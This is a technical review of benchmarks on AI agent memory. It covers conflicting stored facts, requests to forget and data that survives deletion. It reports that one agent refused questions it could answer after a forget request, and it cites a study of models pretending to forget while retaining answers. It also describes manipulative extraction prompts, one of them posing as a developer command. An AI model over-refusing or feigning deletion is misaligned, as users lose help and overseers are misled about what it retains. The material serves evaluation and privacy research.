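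- In a static conflict, a later statement contradicts a fixed fact, such as the user's birthplace. The later statement is false, and the agent should keep the earlier one.
- In a conditional conflict, both statements are true in different circumstances. For example, a user prefers coffee in the morning and milk in the evening.

The histories also contain similar facts about other people in the user's life, which a search might return by mistake. Each question comes right after the session that completes the conflict. Tao and colleagues scored each answer and checked whether the memory supporting the right answer was among the top three search results. The table gives both percentages, with the answer score first.

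| System | Dynamic | Static | Conditional | Average for answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 38 / 55 | 44 / 57 | 84 / 89 | 55 |
| Letta | 40 / 54 | 22 / 42 | 84 / 90 | 49 |
| A-Mem | 36 / 52 | 26 / 36 | 71 / 81 | 45 |
| Mem0 | 12 / 20 | 19 / 29 | 77 / 82 | 36 |
| Memobase | 41 / 59 | 42 / 53 | 24 / 30 | 36 |
| LangMem | 50 / 78 | 19 / 32 | 16 / 20 | 28 |

LangMem was the best system at real updates and the worst at conditional preferences, and it tied for last on false contradictions. A system that lets new statements replace old ones too readily would produce this pattern, though the scores don't prove that LangMem works this way. If a shop chose LangMem for its handling of updates, the system might lose exceptions, such as the 30-day window for anything bought before 1 June. Mem0 had nearly the opposite profile, with 77% on conditional conflicts and 12% on updates.

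MemOS had the best average. One of the paper's authors works at MemTensor, which develops MemOS, so an independent replication would be useful. There are only about 200 static questions, too few to tell MemOS and Memobase apart on that type.

As in STALE, systems sometimes retrieved the right memory and still answered wrongly. LangMem retrieved it for 78% of the dynamic questions but answered only 50% correctly. For most systems and conflict types, though, errors more often came from failing to retrieve the right memory. All six systems also did worse when the competing statements were 20 to 25 sessions apart than when they were 5 to 10 apart. That is discouraging for operators, who may well be replacing a policy that the agent stored months ago.

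A system can answer a question about a static conflict correctly without noticing the contradiction. Tao and colleagues tested for this separately, and no system recognised more than about 25% of the contradictions. Memobase answered 42% of the static questions correctly but recognised only 7% of the contradictions. It may have kept some of the right values because it never took in the false ones.

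MemConflict's marking of static conflicts is open to question because it always counts the earlier value as true. If a user gives one birthplace in March and another in September, one of the statements must be wrong, but their order doesn't show which. The later statement may correct a slip, as in MemoryAgentBench's example of a user who typed "pear" but meant "peas". Unless something else in the chats shows that the later value is false, an agent can get these questions right only by guessing or by favouring the first statement, which is as crude a rule as favouring the newest.

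The conditional scores may also overstate how well an agent would do in practice. The questions name a preference and ask when it applies, for example when the user likes milk. In use, an agent more often knows the circumstances and needs to find the preference that applies. An agent that can say which purchases have a 30-day window might still not recognise that a coat bought on 28 May is one of them.

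### Memories that do not settle the question

Every question in MemConflict has one correct answer. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents 541 cases in which the stored memories don't settle the answer, and the agent has to recognise that and respond sensibly. The cases concern 40 invented people and fall into three groups.

In 193 cases, the answer depends on circumstances that the question leaves out. In one of them, Greg, a seasonal firefighter, asks for advice about drinking around his duty roster. He usually drinks only at weekends, but he has had a drink on a Wednesday with Thursday off and declined one on a Friday before an early equipment check. The answer depends on whether he is on duty the next day, and the newest memory only shows what he did last time.

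In 121 cases, the person keeps switching back and forth between habits. For example, Ethan, a retired accountant, logged every expense for three weeks, then for two weeks, then for ten days, and each time went back to a quick weekly look at his bank balance. If the agent recommends the detailed system he set up most recently, it overlooks that he has given up detailed tracking three times.

In the remaining 227 cases, sources disagree and it is unclear which to trust. For example, Amina, who owns a grocery store, wants to know whether her bank account counts as a business account. Her accountant gave her a printed summary that lists it as personal, but a branch employee and a phone agent both told her it is a business account. The agent can't settle this by trusting the most recent claim or the majority, so it should suggest that she get written confirmation from the bank.

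#### How the models did

Since there is no single right answer, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 separately grade each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities: noticing the conflict, explaining it, matching confidence to the evidence, asking for the missing information, and staying faithful to the stored memories.

In one version of the test, the model received all the relevant memories directly, along with six others on similar topics. None of the five models, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged as much as 15 out of 20. These are the averages for each group of cases:

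| Reason the memories conflict | Graded by GPT-5.4 | Graded by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing circumstances | 14.8 | 15.0 |
| Disagreeing sources | 11.9 | 11.6 |
| Repeated changes | 10.8 | 10.1 |

The models were better at noticing a conflict than at acting sensibly on it. With people who kept changing back and forth, they scored about 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness to the memories but only about 0.7 for asking useful questions. A typical weak response recounts the person's history accurately, then recommends a fixed plan as if the person would stick to it this time.

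The grades are fairly imprecise. Two human graders gave the same score 59% of the time and were within one point of each other 86% of the time. The two models' grades could differ even on whether a response had improved. In one case, GPT-4o advised a student who kept giving up the same piano practice routine. With the six extra memories, its answer was more personal but still didn't explain why the routine kept failing. GPT-5.4 gave this answer a total of 11, up from 8 without the extra memories, while Claude Opus 4.7 gave it 7, down from 9.

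Some of the cases are also less balanced than the paper suggests. In one, Selene wants help planning her week around dialysis. A research coordinator reports that she has had treatment on Monday, Wednesday and Friday afternoons for six months, and her sister has seen her come home exhausted on those days. The evidence against this schedule is Selene's remark that Tuesday and Thursday mornings would suit her better, a general comment that her clinic appointments take up mornings, and some work meetings she has booked. Most people would think the coordinator is probably right. It is still worth checking before planning around medical treatment, but this case is closer to having a likely answer than the paper's description implies.

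#### Fixed rules

Yang and colleagues tried one simple rule for each of the three groups of cases. They took the newest statement when people kept changing, took a majority vote when circumstances were missing, and always preferred the same kind of source when sources disagreed. They conclude that such rules are inadequate for conflicts that the memories can't settle.

That conclusion largely follows from the test's design. Each rule always picks one value, while the grading rewards agents for holding back, so the rules had little chance of scoring well. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often the newest statement would be right in an ordinary memory store. The newest statement would usually be right about a refund window that only the operator can change, for example.

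Two of the practical findings depend less on the grading. A majority vote was tied in 28.0% of the cases with missing circumstances, and decided by at most one memory in 71.5%. A detector that looked for opposing words found only 18% of the conflicts, so an operator can't expect a simple text filter to find the records that need attention.

As an alternative, Yang and colleagues had the model choose a type of response before writing it. The model could commit to an answer, give a conditional one, ask a question, recommend checking, postpone the decision or suggest an easily reversed trial. This improved the responses of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4o but made little overall difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which still committed to an answer in 40% of the cases where sources conflicted.

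#### What the memory system keeps

An agent can respond to a conflict only if its memory system has kept enough of the conflicting information. In a second version of the test, four systems built their own memories from about 48,000 tokens of chats per person. The complete conflict was visible in Letta's memories in 91.7% of cases, in Mem0's in 69.1%, in A-Mem's in 47.0% and in MemOS's in 46.2%.

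MemOS came last here but had the best average in MemConflict. MemConflict checks whether one correct memory is among the top three results, whereas Yang and colleagues require enough memories to show the whole pattern, such as all of Ethan's attempts at budgeting. A system can be good at finding the most relevant record and still miss the others that show why it may not apply.

Partial records often still look useful, so the loss is hard to notice. If the shop's memory keeps "refunds within 14 days" but drops "for purchases from 1 June", the agent has no reason to ask the customer when she bought her coat.

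## Requests to forget made in conversation

A customer who writes "please forget my home address" wants it deleted, but the agent receives her request as an ordinary message. The address stays in the store unless the memory software acts on the request.

In an example from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026), a user tells ChatGPT a fact and asks it to forget it, but the fact reappears in the next exchange. Ohrimenko also tested two small OpenAI models that had the whole conversation in context and instructions to remove whatever the user asked them to. On 40 facts about invented authors, GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy fell from 75% before the requests to 70% after them, while GPT-5 nano's rose from 89% to 95%. Each change amounts to about two answers, so the requests had little effect. Ohrimenko suggests that the rise may come from the request itself, which repeats the fact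 (as in "forget that I live at 12 Mill Lane") and puts it closer to the question, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

Memora's simulated histories also contain deletions, but its score combines them with updates. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BEMULA, a benchmark built entirely around requests to forget.

### The same dialogue with and without the request

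BEMULA has 50 long dialogues, each with a different simulated user. The dialogues average 15 sessions and about 85,000 tokens, and they contain 135 requests to forget in total. Language models wrote them from a plan that fixed when the user would mention each fact and when they would ask the agent to forget it. After every request, a scripted assistant confirms that it has forgotten the information without repeating it.

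Each dialogue also has a control version, in which small talk of similar length replaces the request and the confirmation. The other turns are identical.

The memory system reads one version turn by turn and answers questions about it. The researchers then reset the system and repeat this with the other version. They ask each question in its own new session, so the system has to answer from what it kept. It does not save its answers. Nobody calls a delete function, so the system has to recognise the request to forget as an instruction and carry it out.

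The control version, in which nobody asks the agent to forget anything, makes it possible to tell forgetting on request from poor memory. Suppose users ask an agent to forget 100 facts. The agent recalls 60 of them in the control version but only 15 after the requests, all of them among those 60. The requests therefore worked on 45 of 60 facts, or 75%. Counting every fact the agent fails to recall after the requests would give 85%, which is too high because it includes 40 facts the agent didn't recall even in the control version.

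Xie and colleagues give credit only for those 45 but divide by all 100 questions, so this agent would score 45%. The rule stops a system from earning credit for facts it never learned, but it also means the score isn't the share of known facts that a request removed. An agent that recalled 95 facts and then withheld 45 of them would also score 45%, although the requests would have worked less than half the time. Readers need the control version's recall as well as the forgetting score to tell these two agents apart.

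One control run also can't show how much answers vary by chance. If a system extracts slightly different facts each time it reads a dialogue, it may recall an address in the control version and miss it in the version with the request, even if the request had no effect. BEMULA would count this as forgetting. A second run of the control version would show how often facts disappear without a request to forget them.

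### The five measures

- Retention is the share of target facts that the agent recalls in the control version.
- Forgetting efficacy is the share of questions that the agent answers correctly in the control version but, after the request, answers by saying that the information is unavailable, without revealing it.
- Preservation covers three facts per dialogue that nobody asked the agent to forget. The agent gets credit if it recalls them in both versions.
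- Relearning tests whether the agent can take in new information of the same type. A shop that has removed a customer's old address still has to be able to save her new one.
- Resistance to extraction uses five reworded attempts to get each target fact out of the agent, some of them ordinary questions and some manipulative. The agent gets credit if an attempt works in the control version and fails after the request.

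A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, marks all the answers. A human annotator agreed with it on 98 of 100 sampled marks.

Preservation is hard to interpret because it has the same denominator problem as efficacy. An agent that never learned one of the three facts loses credit even though it deleted nothing. The simplest system tested, a similarity search over the raw messages, cannot delete anything, yet it scored only 67.3% with one of the models. Ordinary retrieval failure probably explains most of the shortfall. Relearning has no control run, so a low score might come from deleting too much or from poor memory.

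Xie and colleagues also report for how many requests an agent passes every question, including the three about other facts in the dialogue. A request with a single target has 11 questions, so an agent with an independent 90% chance of passing each one would pass only 31% of such requests. All five extraction attempts must also succeed in the control version, so a model that always refuses manipulative questions can't pass. The near-zero pass rates below are due to both this strict scoring and poor forgetting.

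### Six kinds of request

| Kind | Requests | Example from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 32 | A medical check-up in December 2024 |
| Several facts | 23 | A plan to study critical care nursing, and a cycling route |
| A whole category | 26 | Everything about the user's finances |
| A conclusion | 13 | How long the user has lived in their current home |
| A period | 20 | Everything from around June 2024 |
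| A replacement | 21 | Forget the old favourite restaurants and remember only Italian ones |

Requests to forget range from blunt commands to hints. Some avoid words like "forget" and "delete", and only make clear that the agent should no longer have the information.

A replacement is an update, so the correct answer is the new value. The agent doesn't need to have recalled the old value in the control version. Marking is stricter than in LongMemEval, because an answer fails if it presents the outdated value as equally valid.

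Requests to forget a conclusion the agent has drawn are the oddest, since the user never stated it. For example, the agent can work out how long someone has lived in their home from their address and move-in date, but it may have no record of the result to delete.

An agent can comply by keeping the address and the date but never stating the conclusion, even when a question leads it through the steps, or by deleting the facts that the conclusion rests on. Xie and colleagues accept either, and they leave the underlying facts out of the preservation questions. The agent must reach the conclusion in the control version, so it gets no credit for being unable to infer it.

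This is a fair way to mark a request that doesn't say which outcome the user wants, but the outcomes are very different. Suppose a shop's agent has inferred from a customer's orders that she is pregnant, and she asks it to forget that. If it keeps the orders and just stops mentioning the pregnancy, any other software that reads the same data can draw the same conclusion. If it deletes the orders, she may be unable to return a pram she bought.

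Deleting the underlying facts can also be difficult. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) contains 456 secrets that ordinary messages imply but don't state, such as that the user's company hired a firm owned by its finance chief's wife. On average, a secret could be worked out from any one of about 16 combinations of messages. Blocking every combination took at least three deletions on average, and a system had to find the right messages to delete among thousands of turns.

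### Better memories did not forget better

Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems, along with a set-up that keeps the full history in the model's context. These are the percentages with GPT-5.6-Luna and then with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the underlying model:

| System | Retention | Efficacy | Preservation | Relearning | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 84.4 / 75.0 | 26.8 / 53.6 | 73.3 / 46.0 | 98.2 / 100.0 | 27.6 / 32.9 |
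| LangMem | 50.4 / 92.0 | 37.9 / 40.6 | 20.0 / 74.0 | 78.9 / 89.5 | 25.6 / 35.7 |
| A-MEM | 80.4 / 73.2 | 33.0 / 29.5 | 59.3 / 54.0 | 88.6 / 93.0 | 24.7 / 21.2 |
| LightMem | 92.9 / 94.6 | 17.9 / 12.9 | 88.0 / 94.0 | 80.7 / 82.5 | 18.0 / 10.4 |
| SimpleMem | 93.3 / 90.6 | 16.1 / 17.9 | 82.7 / 84.7 | 90.4 / 90.4 | 18.7 / 20.0 |
| Plain search | 75.9 / 72.8 | 14.7 / 12.5 | 67.3 / 64.7 | 71.1 / 71.1 | 12.9 / 11.8 |
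| Mem0 | 89.7 / 87.9 | 8.5 / 17.0 | 80.0 / 86.7 | 77.2 / 71.1 | 4.7 / 12.6 |

No system fully passed more than 2 of the 135 requests, and most passed none. Results were similar with a third model, Qwen3-32B, where the highest efficacy was 14.7%.

The systems with the highest retention were among the worst at forgetting. *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?*, a benchmark of forgetting within a single context, also found that stronger memory did not make models better at forgetting.

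The design of most of these systems explains much of this, because a request has no way to remove what they have stored:

- Plain search saves the request as another message and leaves the original where it was.
- SimpleMem condenses each stretch of dialogue into notes once and never edits them.
- LightMem revises its store offline, too late for this test.
- A-MEM can rewrite a related note when a request arrives, but it can't delete one.
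- LangMem can remove notes during the dialogue, though only those its search brings up at that moment. Its standard configuration has removal switched off, and the researchers turned it on.

According to Xie and colleagues, Mem0 can also delete facts as it processes a message, so its low scores need another explanation. The researchers may have run one of the add-only 2.0.x releases that StaleBench examined.

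#### Results by kind of request

Systems handled replacement requests best. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. But the old value could often still be extracted, since no system scored above 30.5% on resistance to extraction for these requests.

These successes inflate the overall efficacy scores. Mem0's 8.5% with GPT-5.6-Luna corresponds to 19 of 224 questions. The published percentages are consistent with one question per replacement request. If that is the case, at least 13 of the 19 successes were replacements, which leaves at most 6 on the 203 questions where the user wanted something removed rather than replaced.

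Requests to forget a whole category or period were the hardest. Only LangMem and the full-history set-up ever exceeded 30% on them. This would be expected if deletion depends on a search, because "everything about my finances" may include a pension, a debt and a salary that no single search returns together.

Even requests about one fact mostly failed. With GPT-5.6-Luna, Mem0 scored zero on them, while A-MEM did best among the memory systems, at 46.2% for requests about one fact and 52.0% for requests about several. Each kind has only 13 to 32 requests, so small differences between kinds mean little, and Xie and colleagues treat this breakdown as descriptive.

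LangMem's efficacy with GPT-5.6-Luna also fell with dialogue length, from 66.7% on the shortest fifth of the dialogues to 21.9% on the longest fifth. An operator who tests a deletion request in a ten-minute chat may therefore get a much better result than a customer with a year of history.

### Leaving the target behind or deleting too much

An agent could forget every target by wiping its entire memory, or by refusing to answer any personal question. Preservation exists to catch this. BEMULA's overall score multiplies the measures so that a zero on efficacy, preservation, relearning or resistance makes the whole score zero:

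score = √(efficacy × resistance) × √(preservation × relearning)

LangMem with GPT-5.6-Luna deleted too much. Xie and colleagues found that it had removed facts that no request mentioned, including a user's street address. Its preservation score of 20.0% somewhat exaggerates the damage, because even in the control version it recalled only about half of the target facts, and it may have recalled no larger a share of the others. Its efficacy score of 37.9% understates how much it forgot on request. Excluding replacements, the published figures imply that it withheld between 57% and 78% of the target facts it had recalled.

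The full-history set-up with DeepSeek had the highest efficacy in the test, at 53.6%, partly because it refused too many questions. It failed 81 of the 150 preservation questions, and in 66 of those cases it replied that it didn't have the information, although everything was still in its context. A request to forget one fact had apparently led the model to stop answering questions about others.

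None of the systems avoided both errors. LangMem with DeepSeek came closest among the memory systems, with 40.6% efficacy and 74.0% preservation. Its overall score of 31.0 was statistically tied with the full-history set-up's 28.5 but clearly higher than those of the other memory systems.

Ohrimenko's experiments show the same trade-off in a simpler setting. The software deleted every message whose similarity to the request exceeded a threshold. With the threshold at 0.2, the model still answered 9% of questions about the facts users wanted gone, and its accuracy on the other facts fell from 100% to 86%. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 removed nearly all the remaining unwanted facts, but accuracy on the others fell to 25.8%.

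Ohrimenko's own system, DeLLM, avoided both errors in this setting. It records which earlier messages the model saw when it wrote each reply. When a user deletes a message, DeLLM also deletes the replies that drew on it, and any later replies that drew on those. To keep these chains short, it shows the model at most five past messages at a time. In a test on 100 simulated people with ten facts each, accuracy on the deleted facts fell from 100% to 2.5%, about the same as for models with no memory. Accuracy on the remaining facts stayed at 100%.

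This is encouraging, but the test was much easier than BEMULA. The requests identified the message to delete, whereas a real user may only say "forget where I live". DeLLM also doesn't link a user's messages to each other. If she has written in one message that she lives in Paris and in another that she runs along the Seine, deleting the first leaves the second, which still suggests where she lives.

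### Declining to mention a memory and no longer having it

If an agent replies "I don't have that information" after a user has asked it to forget something, the reply doesn't show whether the record was deleted. The record may still be stored, but the model withholds it or the search fails to return it.

BEMULA can distinguish an agent that never recalled a fact from one that recalled it and later stopped giving it, but it can't generally tell whether the fact was deleted or just left unsaid. The full-history set-up had the highest efficacy, 53.6%, even though it removes nothing by design. The score measures what the agent says after a request, not the share of records erased.

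If a reworded question brings out the full old address, the agent must still have it somewhere, but five failed attempts don't prove that the address is gone, because a sixth might have worked. For most of the systems that forgot little, ordinary indirect questions worked better than the most overtly manipulative ones, so a leak doesn't require a skilled attacker.

However, a low resistance score does not necessarily mean that the model leaked information. An attempt earns no credit if the model refuses it in both versions, just as it earns none if it succeeds in both. Some of the manipulative attempts may have failed in the control version too, and the published scores don't distinguish these from attempts that succeeded in both versions.

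*GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that several people share, requires the assistant to refuse when someone asks for information they aren't allowed to see, but to act as if it has no memory of information that has been deleted. Refusing a request for deleted information counts as a failure. This is sensible, since "I can't tell you her diagnosis" confirms that there is one. But an assistant can give the right reply while the record is still in its store, and *GateMem* states that it does not certify physical erasure.

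Older work found a similar gap inside language models themselves. Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, trained small models to reply "forgot" when asked about something the prompt had told them to forget. The models learned to do this fairly well, but they still produced the correct answer in their middle layers and replaced it with "forgot" only at the last layer. The researchers described this as pretending to forget. The result doesn't carry over directly to memory stores, because the facts came from training, but it shows that a model can convincingly reply "forgot" while retaining the knowledge.

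An agent's replies alone don't show whether a memory is really gone. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask the same reader model each question twice, once with the records the system's own search finds and once with every surviving record that bears on the secret. They tested a plain store of messages after deleting those that stated the secret outright. Depending on the model, the reader recovered 57% to 60% of the secrets from the search results and 96% to 99% from the full set of surviving records. For more than a third of the secrets, then, the agent didn't reveal the secret because its search missed the evidence.

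An agent can start repeating facts it was asked to forget even if nobody changes its memory, because a new search method might find the old records or a new model might be more willing to use them. In BEMULA, changing only the model raised the full-history set-up's efficacy from 26.8% to 53.6%. An operator who switched from the second model to the first would see facts reappear that customers had asked the agent to forget.

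## Traces that remain after a stored record is deleted

In BEMULA, many requests to forget failed because the memory software never deleted anything. An operator can avoid that problem by deleting the record directly, but the software may have copied the information elsewhere, or other records may imply it. Several audits from 2026 measure what someone can still recover after such a deletion.

### One door code in several places

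In an example from *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026), Alice tells her agent on Monday that her new door code is 74200. That evening, a language model writes a summary of the day and a separate fact, "Alice's door code is 74200". The memory system computes an embedding of each and adds both embeddings to the search index. A week later, the model writes a profile entry from the summary.

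If the operator now deletes only Monday's message, the summary, the fact and the profile entry still contain the code. When someone asks for it, the search finds one of these derived copies, and the agent answers 74200. The delete function worked correctly, since it removed the one record the operator chose.

Copies can also survive in places the agent never reads. A database often leaves the text of a deleted row on disk until new data overwrites it. Some search indexes mark a deleted embedding as unused without removing it, and backups made before the deletion still contain the record. Ameur and colleagues found that version 2.2.1 of Mem0 writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table.

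They planted 35 secrets of this kind in long conversations and then deleted the messages in the ordinary way. All 35 were still readable in the leftover bytes of the system's files. The embeddings also leaked information. In 26 cases, an attacker who knew the sentence's template could use them to pick the right version out of 100. A question-and-answer test can't find leftovers like these because they would not show up in an agent's answers.

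Some models copy secrets into the memories they write more often than others. A model with 1.5 billion parameters copied 14 of the 35 secrets exactly. In a larger test, a model with 7 billion parameters copied 60 of 71. More complete notes make a model more useful, but they also make deleting the original message less effective, because the notes may still contain the secret.

### A score set by the worst tier

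*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much must be deleted from an agent's memory to remove a piece of information. The researchers planted three random tokens, such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, in each of a set of chat histories from LongMemEval. No model could have learned such a string in training or guessed it, so an agent that reproduces it must have got it from memory. The agent stored the original messages, a list of key facts, or a one-sentence summary of each session.

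To extract a token, the researchers asked for it directly, asked what the agent remembered about the user, and used a prompt that posed as a developer's debugging command. After the deletion they tried all three again. They recorded separately how often a token came from the original records and how often it came from the summaries, and called these two levels tiers. The residue score is the rate for the worst tier:

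residue = max(rate from original records, rate from summaries)

In a hypothetical example, after a deletion the agent reveals 0% of the tokens from the original records and 40% from the summaries. The score is the maximum, 40%. The average would be 20%, and lower still if the system had a third tier that never held the tokens. The maximum is the better choice because one surviving copy is enough for a leak, but it can understate the total because different tokens may leak from different tiers.

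Chen and colleagues used 500 histories to measure how easily tokens leak when nobody has deleted anything, but only 50 for the deletion test. These are the residue scores when the agent stored key facts:

| Procedure | What it does | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | Leaves everything in place | 21% | – |
| Original only | Removes the token from the original text, but leaves the old embedding and the summaries | 21% | 22% |
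| Original and new summaries | Also rewrites the affected summaries from the cleaned text | 0% | 0% |
| Full purge | Removes the token from every tier and recomputes the embeddings | 0% | 0% |
| Redaction | Replaces the token with a marker in every tier and recomputes the embeddings | 0% | 0% |

When Gemma's memory held only the original messages, removing the token from them cut the score from 79% to 0%. With key facts in use, Gemma scored 21% both before and after the same deletion, so the agent was probably answering from the key facts alone.

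The three procedures that also changed the summaries all brought the score to zero, so an operator can choose among them on other grounds. For example, a redaction marker keeps the surrounding text intact but shows later readers that something was hidden. These deletions were easy in one respect, because the software had the exact string to remove. A summary that described Alice's address as "two doors from the church" would have been harder to handle. Zero out of 50 histories is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%.

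The 20% figure is not a general rate for what summaries retain. The summaries had dropped most of the tokens before any deletion, as one would expect with meaningless strings. They kept ordinary facts much better: in the larger test, replacing messages with key facts lowered Gemma's recall of paraphrasable facts only slightly, from about 44% to 43%. A diagnosis or a home address would therefore probably survive in a summary more often than a token did. The scoring counts only exact copies, so it would miss some of those cases. It also doesn't check embeddings or caches, although deleting only the original text leaves its old embedding in the index.

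### An agent that never saw the secret

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in pairs. One agent receives a message containing an invented code, and the software builds a summary that includes the code, then deletes the message. The control agent receives a neutral message instead, and everything else is the same. If only the exposed agent can give the code, the code must have come from the deleted message.

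This control version leaves out the fact itself, which shows whether the agent could have known it without being told. BEMULA's control version instead leaves out the request to forget.

When asked one plain question, such as "What is my access code?", Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the deleted code in 136 of 200 cases. In a second set of 200, with new kinds of code and new wording, it did so in 128. The control versions never gave the deleted code.

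The rates of 68% and 64% depend more on the model's answers than on the deletion. The summary in this benchmark is the original records joined word for word, and the model received the whole remaining memory with every question, so it had the full code each time for three of the four kinds of secret. In the first set, it gave the code in 136 of those 150 cases and in none of the other 50, where the code was split across several records. Saleh and colleagues acknowledge that they did no run with the message still in memory, which would show how often the model can give the code at all.

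They also tested whether models can recover a code when no complete copy of it survives. Each code consists of a region, a word and a number. In an invented example, memory holds NORTH, HERON and 4417 as three labelled entries, along with the rule for joining them, but not the full code NORTH-HERON-4417. Qwen, Mistral and Phi-3 rebuilt the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the test set. When the number was missing, they never gave the full code but still gave the region and the word in most cases.

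A search of the store for a deleted string could find nothing even though the remaining records still reveal the information. If one record holds a customer's street and another her house number, a search for "12 Mill Lane" will miss both.

Automated checks can also miss a leak even when the reply contains the secret. Saleh and colleagues' original prompt asked for the answer in one field of a structured reply, but the scoring program read another. On one set of 104 secrets, Mistral and Phi-3 both scored zero, although 77 of Mistral's replies and 78 of Phi-3's contained the code. With the corrected prompt, they scored 72% and 75%. An operator who automates such a check should search the whole reply. It also makes sense to test the check on a secret that nobody has deleted, to confirm that it can detect one.

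Follow-up questions added little. In repeated tests with several questioning strategies, 3,081 of 3,088 recoveries came on the first question. All the strategies chose from the same seven question templates, so a questioner not limited to these templates might recover more on a second attempt.

### Why a filter on new records leaves the old ones

An agent that reveals a deleted code may also save it again, for example in its notes on the conversation. Saleh and colleagues tested a filter to prevent this. When the operator deletes the code, the software stores a keyed fingerprint of it, so that it can recognize the code without keeping a readable copy. The software compares every proposed new record with the fingerprint and rejects any that match.

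The filter blocked every attempt to save the code again, but the agent revealed it as often as before, in 73.5% of cases when asked a scripted series of questions. In a new session, with the earlier questioning removed, it still revealed the code in 68% of cases. The filter checks records as they are saved, and the summary containing the code was already in the store.

A filter is still useful alongside deletion. In 76 cases where Qwen had revealed the code, it revealed the code again in a new session 64 times if the code had not been saved, and all 76 times if the software had saved it. The other two models showed no consistent effect. The filter recognises only the exact form of the code, so a version with a changed capital letter or an extra space would get through.

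### Deleting everything that came from a record

In AfterDeleteBench, deletion worked when the software kept a list of the records used in each summary. When the operator deleted a record, the software also removed every summary that used it and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining records. Recovery then fell to zero in settings where the agent had previously revealed codes.

The result depends on those lists being complete. The benchmark's own code made each summary by joining records, so the exact sources were known. Saleh and colleagues therefore describe the result as an idealised upper bound. In most real systems, a language model writes the summaries, and it may have read older memories or earlier messages that are not listed. Deleting one of these unlisted sources would leave the summary in place.

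The need for such records extends beyond AI. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) argues that an organisation can't delete someone's data without knowing where it is, so a duty to delete data implies a duty to keep track of it. Tracking is harder in memory agents. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, systems that compress their records into summaries may already have destroyed the links that a deletion would need to follow.

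#### Which sources to list

When a model writes a new memory, the software can't see which parts of the input the model used. Ameur and colleagues compared two ways to deal with this. One lists only the three input items whose embeddings are closest to the new memory's. The other lists everything in the input.

When the 7-billion-parameter model summarised whole sessions, the short list left the topic of 13 of the 71 secrets readable after deletion, while the full list left none. A summary that is mostly about something else can mention a door code in passing, so comparing embeddings may not link it to the message that gave the code.

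Ohrimenko, whose system DeLLM also counts everything in the input, gives an example that shows why indirect sources matter. A model receives only the last five messages. The message in which the user said where they lived is no longer among them, but a reply in which the model repeated the information is, so it is still available to the model.

The drawback of the full list is that one deletion removes many memories that never contained the secret. If a memory draws on *f* messages and users delete a random share *p* of all messages, the chance of losing that memory is about

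1 − (1 − *p*)^*f*

If users delete 1% of messages, a memory based on 4 messages has a 3.9% chance of being lost, while one based on 100 messages has a 63% chance.

The measured losses were similar. Each session summary drew on about 180 messages on average, mainly because the model read older summaries while writing new ones. Deleting 1% of the messages removed 73.0% of the derived memories. When the model instead wrote facts from four messages at a time and read no older memories, the loss was 3.8%.

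Losing most of the summaries lowered the answers' score for word overlap with the correct answers from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100. Writing new summaries from the surviving messages restored the score to 27.9, but required one call to the model for each affected session. An operator who expects many deletion requests therefore has good reason to prefer a system that writes its memories from short excerpts.

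#### Making copies unreadable without finding them

Source lists alone don't deal with backups and leftover bytes. Linera, Ameur and colleagues' system, encrypts every memory and uses the source list to compute the keys. It generates a separate key for each original message from a master key. A summary's key depends on the keys of all its listed sources, and a profile entry's key depends on the key of the summary behind it.

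To delete Alice's message, the software changes the master key so that it can never again generate that message's key. Without that message's key, the software can't compute the keys for the summary, the fact or the profile entry either. Every copy of these records becomes unreadable, including those in last night's backup, without anyone having to find the copies first.

Ameur and colleagues tested deletion against an attacker who afterwards obtains all the files and the current keys. The attacker recovered 70 of the 71 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when every record had its own unrelated key, and none with Linera and full source lists. Encrypting each record separately was not enough because the model had already written the secrets into other records.

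Linera can't erase a readable copy that someone took out of the system before the deletion. It also doesn't remove information that arrived separately. If Alice also gave her door code in another message, that message has its own key and stays readable.

### Secrets that other records imply

MemCut, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, covers information that arrives separately from the secret it supports. About eight ordinary messages support each of its 456 secrets. These messages do not derive from the secret, so a source list would not mark them for deletion.

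Zhang and colleagues also tested a more thorough cleanup than deleting only the messages that stated a secret. The memory system searches its store using the user's deletion request and returns 20 candidate messages. The software then deletes ten of these messages and every memory derived from them. In one version it deletes the ten highest-ranked messages, and in the other a language model chooses which ten to delete. Blocking every route to a secret takes at most five deletions, so ten are enough if they include the right messages.

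Zhang and colleagues define native recovery as the reader's success rate when given the system's own search results, and residual recovery as its success rate when given all the surviving evidence. The table gives both percentages, native first, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the model.

| Memory system | Disclosure deleted | Plus ten highest-ranked messages | Plus ten chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
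| Plain search over messages | 59.9 / 98.2 | 22.6 / 60.1 | 10.3 / 44.3 |
| Plain search over sessions | 24.3 / 98.7 | 16.0 / 71.5 | 9.9 / 56.8 |
| MemoryBank | 40.1 / 93.0 | 23.0 / 80.9 | 15.8 / 71.7 |
| Nemori | 59.4 / 85.1 | 41.7 / 67.1 | 30.0 / 52.4 |
| LightMem | 66.0 / 88.8 | 34.6 / 55.0 | 23.0 / 41.9 |

Across all five systems and four models, residual recovery was between 39% and 76% after a cleanup in which the model chose what to delete. Derived copies can't explain this, because the software deleted them with their sources, and the two plain search systems never made any.

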